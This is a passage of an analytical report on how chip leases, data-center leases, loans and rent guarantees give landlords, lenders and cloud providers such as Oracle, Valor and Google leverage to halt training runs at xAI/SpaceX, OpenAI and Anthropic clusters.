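Taking the chips back would take weeks. A $5.4 billion purchase amounts to roughly 1,100 racks of current equipment, all connected to SpaceX's cooling, power and networks inside SpaceX's buildings. Valor's "access agreements" with SpaceX presumably allow Valor to reach its property, but the owner would need somewhere else to run the racks. With so little vacant data center space, it might do better to leave them in place and negotiate. SpaceX would have a strong position because the chips are worth much less without its electricity.

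A missed payment, a demand on the guarantor and a dispute over repossession would also give SpaceX's engineers plenty of warning to save a checkpoint and move the run to chips that SpaceX owns. The run would take longer because it would have fewer chips. A cloud provider that suspends an account doesn't give a lab that warning.

Valor has little reason to be aggressive, because the vehicle's investors need the rent just to recover their money, and an interruption would put that at risk. If the February purchase corresponds to the second lease in the prospectus, the total rent is $6.63 billion. From that, the vehicle would have to repay the $3.5 billion it borrowed, plus at most $1.3 billion in interest over five years at 7.375%. The investors would have about $1.8 billion left, slightly less than the $1.9 billion they put in. Most of their profit would then have to come from what the chips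 are worth after five years, or from leasing them again.

Valor also has far more money in SpaceX than in the chips. Funds and companies that Gracias runs held about 503 million SpaceX shares before the listing, worth about $68 billion at the expected price of $135 a share. If Valor seized the chips and SpaceX's share price fell by 3%, those holders would lose more than all the equity in the February purchase. But Gracias has duties to the chip fund's investors, who may own no SpaceX shares and could want a tougher response.

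The lenders would probably be less patient. According to Catenaa, Apollo passed about half of the first loan on to clients, and insurers and asset managers bought part of the second. These investors have no seat on SpaceX's board and would care much more about a late payment than about a reckless training run.

### Which cloud levers disappeared

At Colossus, no provider can suspend an account or end a service contract on 30 days' notice. SpaceX still pays for some public cloud hosting and rents space in other companies' data centers, so one of those providers could probably disrupt some of its products. But SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II in May 2026, according to the prospectus text that Willison quoted.

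To add capacity next year, SpaceX depends on other companies for chips, financing and electricity instead of on a cloud provider. For Colossus II, it gets generating equipment from a joint venture in which an outside company, Solaris, holds 50.1%. Any of these suppliers could slow an expansion.

Colossus also lacks the outside record keeper that Heim and colleagues had in mind. Valor and Apollo can tell whether SpaceX has paid its rent, but not whether the chips are training one large model or serving millions of users.

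The new outside claims are nearly all financial. If SpaceX keeps paying and otherwise complies with the leases, Valor's vehicles have no published right to object to a training run. A lease could forbid certain uses of the chips or require the tenant to follow a safety policy, but Apollo mentions no such condition in its descriptions of the deals. A lender would have little reason to ask for one unless it thought the training threatened its repayment.

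### What SpaceX's money changed

xAI would have struggled to pay for these leases alone. If all three run for five years, as the February lease does, they cost about $4 billion a year on average. SpaceX's AI business, which includes advertising on the social network X, had total revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. A lab in that position has to keep raising money from investors, and a bad year could have given the chip owners real power over its computing.

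SpaceX as a whole had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, including $11.4 billion from its Starlink internet service and related business. It ended the year with $24.7 billion in cash, and the June 2026 share sale was set to raise another $75 billion before fees. With SpaceX behind the leases, a missed rent payment became much less likely.

Lenders charged less interest as a result. The first Apollo loan, from late 2025, carried interest of roughly 10%, according to Private Equity Wire's *Apollo makes $250m in unrealised gains from xAI*. The February notes, which SpaceX guaranteed, pay 7.375%, a difference of about $92 million a year on $3.5 billion. The first loan also rose from 99 cents on the dollar to as much as 106 after the companies announced the merger. Interest rates can change for other reasons, but the same lender was financing the same kind of chips for the same user only a few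 months apart.

SpaceX then refinanced most of the debt that came with xAI. Octus, which covers credit markets, reported that SpaceX had arranged a $20 billion bridge loan to replace $17.5 billion of debt at X and xAI. A bridge loan is a short-term loan meant to last until the borrower arranges longer-term funding. SpaceX completed a refinancing on March 2, 2026.

This removed a claim that was more directly tied to the data centers than most. xAI had borrowed about $5 billion in June 2025, mostly at around 12% interest. CTC and several other data center subsidiaries had guaranteed the debt, so lenders could have pursued them directly if xAI had stopped paying. Repayment normally ends such guarantees.

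The refinancing does not seem to have covered the chip leases. The ordinary loans and notes of X and xAI in the prospectus add up to $17.5 billion without the sale-leaseback. In June SpaceX still listed all three Valor leases, on which it had paid $1.9 billion in the first four months of the year. Apollo's summary of the February deal, which mentions the June listing, still describes SpaceX as the tenant and gives 2031 as the notes' due date. SpaceX had therefore not bought the chips by then. It could probably afford to buy some of them, but buying chips it already uses would leave less money for new ones.

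The merger also caused a technical default. SpaceX had a $1.5 billion credit line with a group of banks, and the agreement limited how much its subsidiaries could owe. Taking on xAI's debt broke that limit on the day the merger closed. A month later, the banks waived the breach and amended the agreement to permit the refinancing. They had little to worry about because SpaceX had not used the credit line at all in 2025. The breach could have been serious for a borrower that needed the money, but it had no apparent effect on Colossus.

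### A larger parent with larger bills

SpaceX's money will protect Colossus only while it lasts. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX had revenue of $7.8 billion and a loss of $541 million (Fortune, 2026). Its capital spending in the same quarter was about $18.4 billion (Bavto, 2026). At that rate, the $75 billion from the share sale would pay for about a year of construction and equipment. The money may last longer, because SpaceX has other income and can slow its spending. But if it keeps spending more than twice its revenue on construction and equipment, it will need lenders or shareholders again, and they can set conditions.

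SpaceX now rents part of the cluster to other companies, including Anthropic. These agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, while the three chip leases cost about $1 billion a quarter on average. The rental income makes SpaceX less likely to default on those leases and gives it a commercial reason to keep Colossus running, whatever happens to its own models.

Joining SpaceX gave Colossus's owner more to lose in a dispute with the US government. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for federal agencies, and it warns investors that the government can end its contracts "at its convenience and without advance notice". One unnamed customer, probably the US government, provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $3.9 billion. Officials could threaten these contracts to stop a training run at Colossus, even without a law that let them halt it. SpaceX could refuse,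 but the contracts would be worth more than its AI business earned in 2025.

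## Clusters built for one lab but owned by others: Stargate and Anthropic Direct

xAI nearly trained its models in Abilene, Texas, instead of Memphis. It had a deal in view with Oracle for a data center there, but Musk lost patience with the pace of construction, according to Siegler, in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*. OpenAI uses the site now. Abilene became the first project of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025.

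OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips at Abilene, though people often call it OpenAI's data center. It buys computing power from Oracle, which rents the buildings from a group of investors. At its newest sites, under an arrangement called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in buildings that other companies own and run for it. Both labs get a large dedicated cluster without paying for it up front. Oracle can still close OpenAI's account, but under Anthropic Direct there may be no outside company that could cut Anthropic off in the same way.

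### Abilene, contract by contract

The Abilene campus covers 875 acres and will have eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of power, according to CoStar's *First Stargate data center project lands $7.1 billion construction loan* (2025). Lancium supplies the land and the power infrastructure. Crusoe, a data center developer, is putting up the buildings and owns them through a joint venture with Blue Owl (the investment firm behind Meta's Hyperion) and a smaller fund called Primary Digital Infrastructure.

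The venture borrowed most of the money. *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project* (Coen, 2025) reported a $2.3 billion loan for the first phase, which has two buildings and 206 megawatts. Four months later, a group of lenders led by JPMorgan added $7.1 billion for the other six buildings, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion in cash.

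Oracle has leased the whole site for 15 years. It planned to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and sell their computing power to OpenAI. Oracle therefore has far more money in the servers than the venture has in the buildings.

The companies have kept the contracts private. The table shows whom each party could act against and the usual grounds for doing so in each kind of contract.

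| Party | What it provides | Whom it could act against | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Land and power infrastructure | The joint venture | Unpaid charges or another serious breach |
| JPMorgan and other lenders | Construction loans | The joint venture | A loan default, or failure to meet the conditions for the next payment |
| Joint venture | Buildings | Oracle | Unpaid rent or another breach of the lease |
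| Oracle | Chips and computing service | OpenAI | Unpaid bills, a forbidden use or another breach |
| OpenAI | Payment | Oracle | Late or inadequate service |

Any dispute Lancium had would be with the joint venture, because three contracts separate Lancium from OpenAI. If the venture rents its land, Lancium could end the lease after a serious breach, and the venture would lose its right to keep buildings there. Lenders rarely accept that risk, so they usually require the landowner to notify them of a breach and give them time to fix it.

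The lenders have the most influence during construction. A bank normally pays out a construction loan in stages, so it can withhold the next payment if the work falls behind schedule or goes over budget. That would delay the unfinished buildings without affecting servers in the finished ones.

Once the buildings are complete, the lenders' main remedy is foreclosure, which would make them or a buyer Oracle's new landlord. Oracle probably has a non-disturbance agreement, which lets a tenant that meets its obligations stay if the owner defaults. Even without one, the lenders would want Oracle to stay because its rent repays the loans.

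The joint venture could end Oracle's lease if Oracle stopped paying. OpenAI could then lose its computing power even if it had paid Oracle every month, because its right to use the servers doesn't include a right to occupy the building. It would have to negotiate with the venture for the space and with Oracle for the chips. This is unlikely to happen quickly, because Oracle is a large company with other income, and the venture would have to clear eight buildings full of Oracle's equipment before a new tenant could move in.

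If Oracle delivers a building late, OpenAI may be able to withhold payment or cancel part of its order. That would protect OpenAI's money but would not give it a replacement cluster.

### Oracle as OpenAI's new cloud provider

Oracle owns the servers at Abilene and rents them to OpenAI. This makes it a cloud provider to OpenAI, as Microsoft is, even though OpenAI uses the whole cluster. Oracle's standard cloud agreement allows it to suspend a customer over a security threat, illegal use or a breach of its acceptable-use rules. If OpenAI's negotiated contract also allows suspension, Oracle's administrators could stop a training run within minutes, without entering the building.

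When OpenAI moved from Microsoft to Oracle, Oracle gained the same type of leverage over it that Microsoft had. OpenAI could turn to another supplier when Microsoft refused to build more data centers, but being able to switch does not protect a training run already under way on Oracle's machines.

Siegler describes an earlier plan in which Oracle would have rented the servers to Microsoft, which would have provided them to OpenAI. Either company could then have cut OpenAI off. Microsoft decided not to take on the commitment, so OpenAI now has only one cloud provider at Abilene.

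Oracle has less reason than Microsoft to obstruct OpenAI. It does not sell frontier models of its own, so it gains no competitive advantage from slowing OpenAI's research. It also needs the revenue. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. Oracle's 15-year lease at Abilene will probably outlast that agreement, and Oracle must pay the rent whether or not OpenAI stays.

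Oracle might find another customer, however. In March 2026 Microsoft arranged to rent space at Abilene that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped. Finding someone to take over hundreds of thousands of chips at short notice would be harder, since Microsoft was renting new space and could plan for it. But Oracle would be offering the chips at a site that another large company had wanted.

### What OpenAI controls at the later sites

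In September 2025 OpenAI named five more Stargate sites. It planned three with Oracle, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and the Midwest. It planned the other two with SoftBank, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. OpenAI has since announced large projects in Pike County, Ohio, and Effingham County, Georgia, where it has a more direct role.

| Site | OpenAI's position | Other companies' part | Status in late 2026 |
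|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Cloud customer | Joint venture owns buildings; Oracle owns chips | Partly in use, with construction continuing |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Cloud customer | Oracle owns chips | Under construction |
| Shackelford County, Texas | User, probably through Oracle | Vantage Data Centers is building the campus | Under construction |
| Pike County, Ohio | Tenant for 20 years | SB Energy will own the buildings | Lease announced in August |
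| Effingham County, Georgia | Developer | Georgia Power will supply electricity | Planned, with first power in 2028 |

Abilene seems to be running late. Its developers expected to finish by mid-2026, but Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* still listed it as under construction after Texas introduced a moratorium on new data center approvals. The moratorium had little effect on projects already underway.

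The New Mexico site has the same arrangement as Abilene, on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100 chips by the end of 2028, nearly 11 times what Epoch AI estimated for Amazon's Indiana campus at the end of 2025. Oracle owns the chips, so its leverage over OpenAI will grow as the site grows.

Vantage is building a campus called Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, and a separate company, VoltaGrid, will run the campus's gas power plant. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that construction was well under way when Texas approved the full plant in November 2026. Vantage normally leaves the servers to its tenants, so it would probably have only a landlord's powers there.

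OpenAI's direct leases are with SB Energy. In January 2026, OpenAI signed one for a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Milam County, and OpenAI and SoftBank each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy. OpenAI therefore owns part of its landlord, but as a minority shareholder it can't by itself make SB Energy overlook unpaid rent.

The Pike County lease is much bigger. Deutscher puts the campus at 10 gigawatts, while OpenAI puts its own capacity there at about 8. Cooling and other overheads could account for the difference, since they take about a sixth of the power in Van Nieuwerburgh's example. If OpenAI runs the computers itself, as it reportedly plans to, no cloud provider will be able to suspend its access there. SB Energy will have a landlord's rights, and Nvidia will have whatever rights it obtained in return for its guarantee.

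The Georgia project comes closest to ownership. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, OpenAI describes itself as "designing and developing" the site, known as Project Camellia. It is contracting directly with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts, so there would be no landlord between the company and the utility. Georgia Power will deliver the power between 2028 and 2032.

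However, OpenAI could sell the finished buildings to an investor and lease them back. It also has to find money for the chips. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) gives the cost in its title, but at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices the buildings and power connections for 3.2 gigawatts would cost about $42 billion, and the computers another $90 billion, so the $30 billion must leave out most of the computers. OpenAI could own the buildings and still lease the computers from a finance company.

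The Stargate joint venture may own very little. By May 2025 it had incorporated but not invested in Abilene, according to the *Financial Times* report that Siegler quotes. The known owners and developers at the later sites are separate companies. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) still described the $500 billion plan as something its organizers had to turn into infrastructure.

"Stargate" is mostly a name for a group of separate deals. SoftBank could not use its part in the joint venture to stop a run at Abilene, because Oracle controls the servers there. In Pike County, SoftBank's influence comes from SB Energy's ownership of the buildings.

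### How Anthropic Direct works

Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in November 2025, with the first sites in Texas and New York. AFP's *AI startup Anthropic announces $50 bn data center investment* (2025) described the plan as a partnership with Fluidstack, a British company that develops and runs AI data centers. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* reported that Anthropic had also hired former Google data center managers and discussed securing at least 10 gigawatts over several years. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price per gigawatt, that would cost about $410 billion. Few companies could pay that themselves, and Anthropic's plan relies on other companies to pay.

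Anthropic makes the commitments in two stages:

1. A partner finds land and power and puts up the building. Anthropic promises to use it for many years, often before construction begins. The partner takes that promise to its lenders.
2. Closer to the opening, Anthropic chooses the chips and leases them from another company. A contractor installs them in the building and keeps the site running.

Global Data Center Hub quotes Anthropic describing this as a way "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Buildings and power take longest to arrange, while the best choice of chip may change within a year or two. Choosing late also lets Anthropic make chip suppliers compete for its orders. The first of these sites opened in 2026.

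If chips become scarce, the delay could leave Anthropic owing rent on a building that it can't fill. It has reduced that risk by preparing its software to run on four families of chips, but it can't use a building until at least one supplier delivers.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces two sets of loans behind part of the plan. One paid for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which a financing company leases to Anthropic with conditional support from the chip maker Broadcom. In the other, five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data center space. Fluidstack rents that space for Anthropic, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying. The building loans come to $10.6 million a megawatt, close to JLL's average cost for a building without computers.

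At these five sites, Anthropic depends on Fluidstack keeping its lease on each building. If Fluidstack went bankrupt, the owner could have a claim against it even if Anthropic's payments were up to date. Anthropic would want a step-in right, which would let it take over Fluidstack's lease and pay the owner directly. The owner might welcome that, because it would otherwise have to get Anthropic to move out and find a new tenant.

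Anthropic has also made deals directly with building owners. Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency miner, agreed to lease it 191 megawatts for 20 years, according to ServerNews' *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic* (2026). TeraWulf, which also began in cryptocurrency mining, has recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counts it among Anthropic's commitments. Such companies had secured large power connections for mining, and AI labs now pay well for those connections. A direct lease removes the risk that an intermediary will fail.

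Whether a supplier can still cut Anthropic off depends on who administers the servers. Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. If Fluidstack's technicians only replace parts and maintain the cooling, Anthropic controls the accounts. If Fluidstack also controls logins and starts jobs, its staff could lock Anthropic out as quickly as Oracle could lock out OpenAI.

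Fluidstack would still have a weaker claim to the machines than Oracle has at Abilene. Oracle owns the servers there, so OpenAI cannot keep them by hiring another administrator. If a contractor running chips leased to Anthropic resigned or broke its contract, Anthropic would keep the chips and could bring in its own staff or another contractor, perhaps after several days of disruption.

### What the large figures in Anthropic's filing mean

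Anthropic's commitments are so large that journalists have mixed several of them up. The figures below come from accounts of its October 2026 prospectus and of a later amendment.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $482 million | Spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 |
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by June 30 that had not begun |
| $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum purchases agreed by June 30 |
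| $125.2 billion | Rent over five years under Anthropic Direct, without interest |
| $900.9 billion | Total purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 amendment |

The $482 million equals only about 5% of the $8.9 billion that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic in the same six months.

The $321.4 billion is committed future rent. Global Data Center Hub reports that the leases start between 2026 and 2028 and that the total was only $50.2 billion six months earlier. Some of it may fall outside Anthropic Direct. Accounting rules can treat a contract as a lease if it gives the customer control of particular equipment, so a cluster that a cloud provider reserves for Anthropic might count too. Treating the whole figure as the price of Anthropic's own data centers would therefore probably overstate how far the company has moved away from the cloud.

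The $125.2 billion figure comes from Forlini and deserves more caution than the others. Forlini writes that Anthropic began making commitments for Anthropic Direct around September 30, 2026, but the program must have started earlier, since Anthropic announced the Fluidstack sites in 2025 and opened the first Anthropic Direct facility in 2026. The date may apply only to the group of leases that the $125.2 billion covers.

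Forlini also describes a $417 billion deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025. But Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases on that date at about $105 billion combined, which is too little to include such a deal. The headline figure of up to $567 billion appears to add the $417 billion to a separate estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs between 2028 and 2031. The low end of that estimate is easy to confuse with the $125.2 billion in rent.

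If the rent figure is right, Anthropic would pay about $25 billion a year. The five-year term matches its chip leases with Broadcom, while building and power contracts can last 20 years, so most of the rent is probably for chips. The rent would take more than a third of Anthropic's revenue, which was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic could pay that in a good year, but a sharp fall in revenue would give the companies that own its chips much more influence over it.

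The totals have kept growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. These totals cover cloud contracts as well as Anthropic Direct, so adding the $321.4 billion or the $125.2 billion to them would probably count the same money twice.

Some of this computing power may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of the November 2 amendment, found that $213.8 billion of what was then an $895.4 billion total, or nearly a quarter, was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier's ability to get financing, buildings or permits. Only $4.3 billion of that was due in the following year, so most of the uncertainty concerns clusters that do not yet exist.

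Such a contract can fail through no fault of the lab. Nscale, one of Anthropic's suppliers, has promised its "best efforts" to obtain financing. With another supplier, Lambda, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building. A bank that turned down Nscale or a landlord that refused Lambda could therefore reduce Anthropic's future computing power without having any contract with Anthropic. Neither could affect a model that Anthropic was already training elsewhere.

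### Theseus

In August 2026 Anthropic added a partner that can own many sites at once, Theseus Infrastructure. It announced the company with Macquarie Asset Management, an Australian investment manager, and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie (2026) describes Theseus as a platform to develop and operate data centers, at first mainly in the United States, and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements.

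Anthropic will be the anchor tenant, the main customer for whom Theseus designs each site. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the platform. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, concludes that Anthropic will neither own nor fund the sites. The announcement is less definite about the funding, since Macquarie's funds and GIC will provide "the majority of the equity for each project", which leaves room for other investors, possibly including Anthropic. Lenders will presumably provide much of the remaining money.

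The partners have not given a total, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Anthropic, GIC, Macquarie Team Up on Data Center Development*. They also have not announced who will supply the chips. Theseus may operate the building while Anthropic operates the servers, as a landlord and tenant normally would, but the word "operate" in the announcement could cover both the building and the servers.

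Theseus simplifies Anthropic's relations with landlords. At the Fluidstack sites, Anthropic relies on a company that rents from five owners. With Theseus, it would lease directly from one. But Theseus would gain bargaining power as it built more sites. In a dispute over one building, it could refuse to start the next, and Anthropic would have to find another developer with land and power ready.

GIC also invested in Anthropic, helping lead its $30 billion fundraising in February 2026, so ending a lease early would damage both its investments. Macquarie's funds, which have other clients' money to protect, might be quicker to enforce the lease.

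### The two arrangements compared

Anthropic Direct involves more outsiders than Abilene. At Abilene, OpenAI depends on a landowner, a joint venture and its lenders, and Oracle. At a Fluidstack site with leased TPUs, Anthropic depends on the building's owner and its lenders, Fluidstack, the chips' owner and its lenders, and two guarantors. Both labs also depend on chip makers and electricity suppliers.

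How easily one outsider could stop a run depends little on how many are involved. Oracle supplies the chips, the space and the administrators, so it could withdraw all three at once. Anthropic's suppliers each provide one part, and most have rights only after a missed payment or another breach.

| What a cloud provider can do | OpenAI at Abilene | Anthropic Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account over a forbidden use | Oracle may do so if its contract allows | No one, if Anthropic controls the servers |
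| Act after a missed payment | Oracle can suspend service | Building and chip owners can end their leases, which takes longer |
| Leave without a breach | Depends on Oracle's contract | Unlikely once a long lease has begun |
| Decline to provide the next cluster | Oracle | Developers, lenders and chip suppliers, each for its own part |
| Monitor use | Oracle has billing and hardware data | The site operator can see electricity use |

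The third row follows from how the buildings are financed. A bank will lend against 20 years of rent only if it expects the tenant to stay and the landlord to let it stay. A clause that let either side end the lease on 30 days' notice would undermine that expectation. Oracle's contract with OpenAI probably lacks such a clause too, since Oracle needs OpenAI's payments to cover its own rent.

Leasing the building and the chips from different suppliers also changes what happens after one of them leaves. If Oracle cut off OpenAI, OpenAI would lose the cluster but would probably stop paying for it, and Oracle would be left with the lease. If a landlord ended one of Anthropic's building leases after a breach, Anthropic could still owe rent on the chips inside and would have to find space for them in a market with almost none available. Losing a chip lease would be easier to survive, since Anthropic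 could keep the building and fill it with another supplier's chips.

Anthropic Direct removes more of the outside oversight that Heim and colleagues wanted. A company that only runs Anthropic's building lacks the kind of usage records Oracle has and could report only how much electricity the site drew. A large training run often draws heavy, fairly constant power for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls with the time of day. The operator might therefore guess whether Anthropic was training a model or serving users, but it would have trouble proving it, especially if the site did both.

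Anthropic still relies mostly on cloud companies. It also bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, about half its computing bill, because demand had outgrown its long-term supply. Anthropic plans to replace such purchases as its dedicated sites open. A construction delay or a failed loan at one of those sites would prolong its dependence on suppliers that can cut it off.

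## Landlords and the companies that guarantee the rent

Anthropic Direct works only if developers can borrow money for the buildings. A lender that finances a 20-year lease must judge whether an AI lab will still pay rent long after today's chips have worn out, and many lenders want a financially stronger company to back the lab's promise to pay. Google has agreed to support the rent at sites for Anthropic in New York and Kentucky. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the value of OpenAI's campus in Ohio. Bankers call this support a backstop.

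A guarantor usually wants something in return and may ask for the right to take over the lease. If a cloud provider is the guarantor, a lab could therefore stop using its servers and the provider could still have a claim on the lab's building.

### What a lease lets a landlord do

A data center lease requires the landlord to provide the space and usually a stated amount of power and cooling. The tenant promises to pay rent and follow other terms. If the tenant breaks one, the landlord sends a notice, and the tenant has a set time, called a cure period, to fix the problem. Leases commonly allow a few days for missed rent and 30 days or more for other breaches. If the tenant doesn't fix the breach in time, the breach becomes an event of default. The landlord can then end the lease and claim the unpaid rent, though it may need a court order to remove a tenant that refuses to leave.

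Most of these terms concern money or the building. A few could affect what the tenant does with its servers.

| Clause | What it usually requires | Could it reach a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The tenant uses the space only as a data center | Not normally, because training is ordinary data center work |
| Compliance with law | The tenant obeys laws and government orders | Yes, if a law or order forbids the run |
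| Interference | The tenant does not overload equipment or disturb neighbors | Only if the run causes a physical problem |
| Site rules | Visitors and staff follow safety and security procedures | Very unlikely |
| Subletting | The tenant asks before giving the space to another company | No, but it can affect which lab moves in |

Under the compliance clause, a lab that ignored a regulator's order to stop a run would break its lease as well as the law. It could fix the breach and keep the building by stopping the run.

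A landlord could ask for a narrower permitted-use clause, such as one requiring the lab to follow its own published safety policy. But the landlord's bank would see the clause as another way for the lease to end early, and the landlord would have trouble checking whether the lab had complied.

### The contracts behind a New York campus

In August 2025 Google agreed to support the rent that Fluidstack pays at a TeraWulf data center campus near Buffalo, New York. *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the campus through Fluidstack. TeraWulf published the contract, *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), in which the landlord agrees to accept Google as its tenant if Fluidstack fails. The public copy leaves out the lease and the schedule of fees, so outsiders can't check which uses the lease permits.

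Several companies stand between the land and the lab:

| Company | Its position |
|---|---|
| Somerset Operating Company | Owns the land, about 621 acres |
| Terawulf Brookings | Leases 43.5 acres from Somerset |
| Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary | Leases those acres from Brookings and owns the building |
| Fluidstack | Leases data center space from Akela |
| Anthropic | Uses the space through a contract with Fluidstack |

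If Brookings stopped paying Somerset, Somerset might end its lease, and everyone lower in the table could lose the site. Fluidstack has a non-disturbance agreement to prevent this. Somerset and Brookings must warn Fluidstack before ending either of the leases above its own, and Fluidstack may fix the other company's breach. If it can't, it can stay on the terms of its existing lease.

This protects Fluidstack, and would protect Google if it took over Fluidstack's lease. Anthropic is not a party to the agreement with Google. Apart from one promise to Fluidstack's largest customers, Anthropic has only the protection it negotiated with Fluidstack.

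Google's guarantee covers $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations after an expansion of the original deal, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*. In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for about 14% of TeraWulf. Fluidstack's contracts are worth $6.7 billion to TeraWulf over an initial ten years, or about $56 million a month if paid in equal installments.

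### Google's rights when Fluidstack stops paying

Akela can't end Fluidstack's lease over a missed payment without first telling Google. Google can then choose to pay the missing rent, but it doesn't have to. If it chooses to pay, it must say so within 15 days and pay within 30 days of receiving a correct invoice, which Akela has to submit through Google's supplier system. If Google does this, Fluidstack's missed payment never becomes an event of default.

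If nobody pays the rent, or if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Akela sends Google a default notice. Google then has 30 days to confirm what has happened and decide whether to take over the lease or reject it. If Google takes over the lease, it pays the overdue rent and replaces Fluidstack as Akela's tenant. If it rejects the lease, the lease ends immediately and Google pays Akela a termination fee.

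Google can refuse to take over the lease only if the default happens after the first six years or if the equipment installed in the building can draw less than 50% of an agreed amount of power. Because the power test is based on how much the machines could draw, a lab would pass it even with most of them switched off.

These conditions make sense for Akela and its lenders, because Akela owes the most debt in the early years and a large group of working servers is a sign that the building is useful to somebody. The conditions also help protect a lab in the middle of a frontier training run. Such a run would probably need most of the building's machines, so Google couldn't let the lease end and pay the fee instead before the seventh year.

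If Google rejects the lease, it pays a termination fee and receives a share of Akela, the landlord, equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the site. For example, if the site cost $4 billion and the fee was $3 billion, Google would own 75% of Akela. The fee would go into an account chosen with Akela's lenders, so it would probably repay much of the debt. Google could therefore end up controlling the landlord of a nearly finished campus with little debt and no tenant.

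If Fluidstack misses rent but isn't insolvent, Google can also defer the decision and keep paying whatever rent Fluidstack doesn't. Akela must try to recover the money from Fluidstack, in court if necessary, and pass it on to Google. At $56 million a month, keeping the building open for a year would cost Google about $670 million, far less than the $3.2 billion it might otherwise have at risk.

### What happens to the lab

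If Google takes over the lease, it must offer Fluidstack's largest customers time to leave. A customer qualifies if its contract with Fluidstack requires at least 200 megawatts and it still has equipment in the building. Google must offer to let it stay on commercially reasonable terms for up to 12 months, or until the lease's initial term ends if that comes sooner. The customer can enforce this promise even though it didn't sign the agreement.

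The customer would have to follow Google's policies at the site, including any security policy, and Google could keep representatives there at all times. For Anthropic, that would mean having employees of a rival lab's owner near its servers. They would have no automatic right to log in, but they could learn which equipment Anthropic used and when it brought in more.

The agreement doesn't offer the customer a similar transition if Google rejects the lease. Google gets up to 120 days to remove any equipment it owns. Anthropic would have to rely on its contract with Fluidstack, which may give it some time to leave, or negotiate directly with Akela.

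Suppose Fluidstack is in the second year of its lease and misses a payment on March 1, 2027. Akela notifies Google the next day, every notice arrives the day it is sent, and Fluidstack's own cure period has run out by March 17.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Fluidstack doesn't pay its rent |
| March 2 | Akela notifies Google and sends an invoice |
| March 17 | Google's last day to announce that it will pay |
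| March 18 | If Google has not done so, Akela sends a default notice |
| April 1 | Google's last day to pay the invoice, if it promised to |
| April 17 | Google's last day to take over, reject or defer |

The lab's position depends on what Google decides.

| Google's decision | What follows | When the lab loses the building |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the missed rent | Fluidstack's lease continues | It doesn't |
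| Defers | Google covers the rent that Fluidstack doesn't pay | Not while Google keeps paying and Fluidstack stays solvent |
| Takes over on April 17 | Google becomes the tenant by May 2 | About May 2, 2028, if the lab gets the full 12 months |
| Rejects on April 17 | Fluidstack's lease ends that day | April 17, 2027, unless another contract gives it more time |

If Google had the right to reject the lease, it could do so on March 18, 17 days after the missed payment, without waiting until April 17. Akela must notify Google but doesn't have to notify Anthropic, so Anthropic might not know that Fluidstack was behind on its rent unless Fluidstack told it.

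A takeover could also interrupt a training run. Google and the customer have up to a month to agree on terms for the transition, and during that month Google only has to let the customer in to remove its equipment. A run due to finish on June 1 could therefore stop on May 2. Anthropic could reduce this risk by starting negotiations as soon as it learned of the default. But Google competes with Anthropic and could press for better terms, because Anthropic would have a half-finished model and very few other places to put its machines.

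Anthropic could ask for a step-in right, but it would have to agree with Akela and Google on whose right came first.

### If the landlord objects to the training

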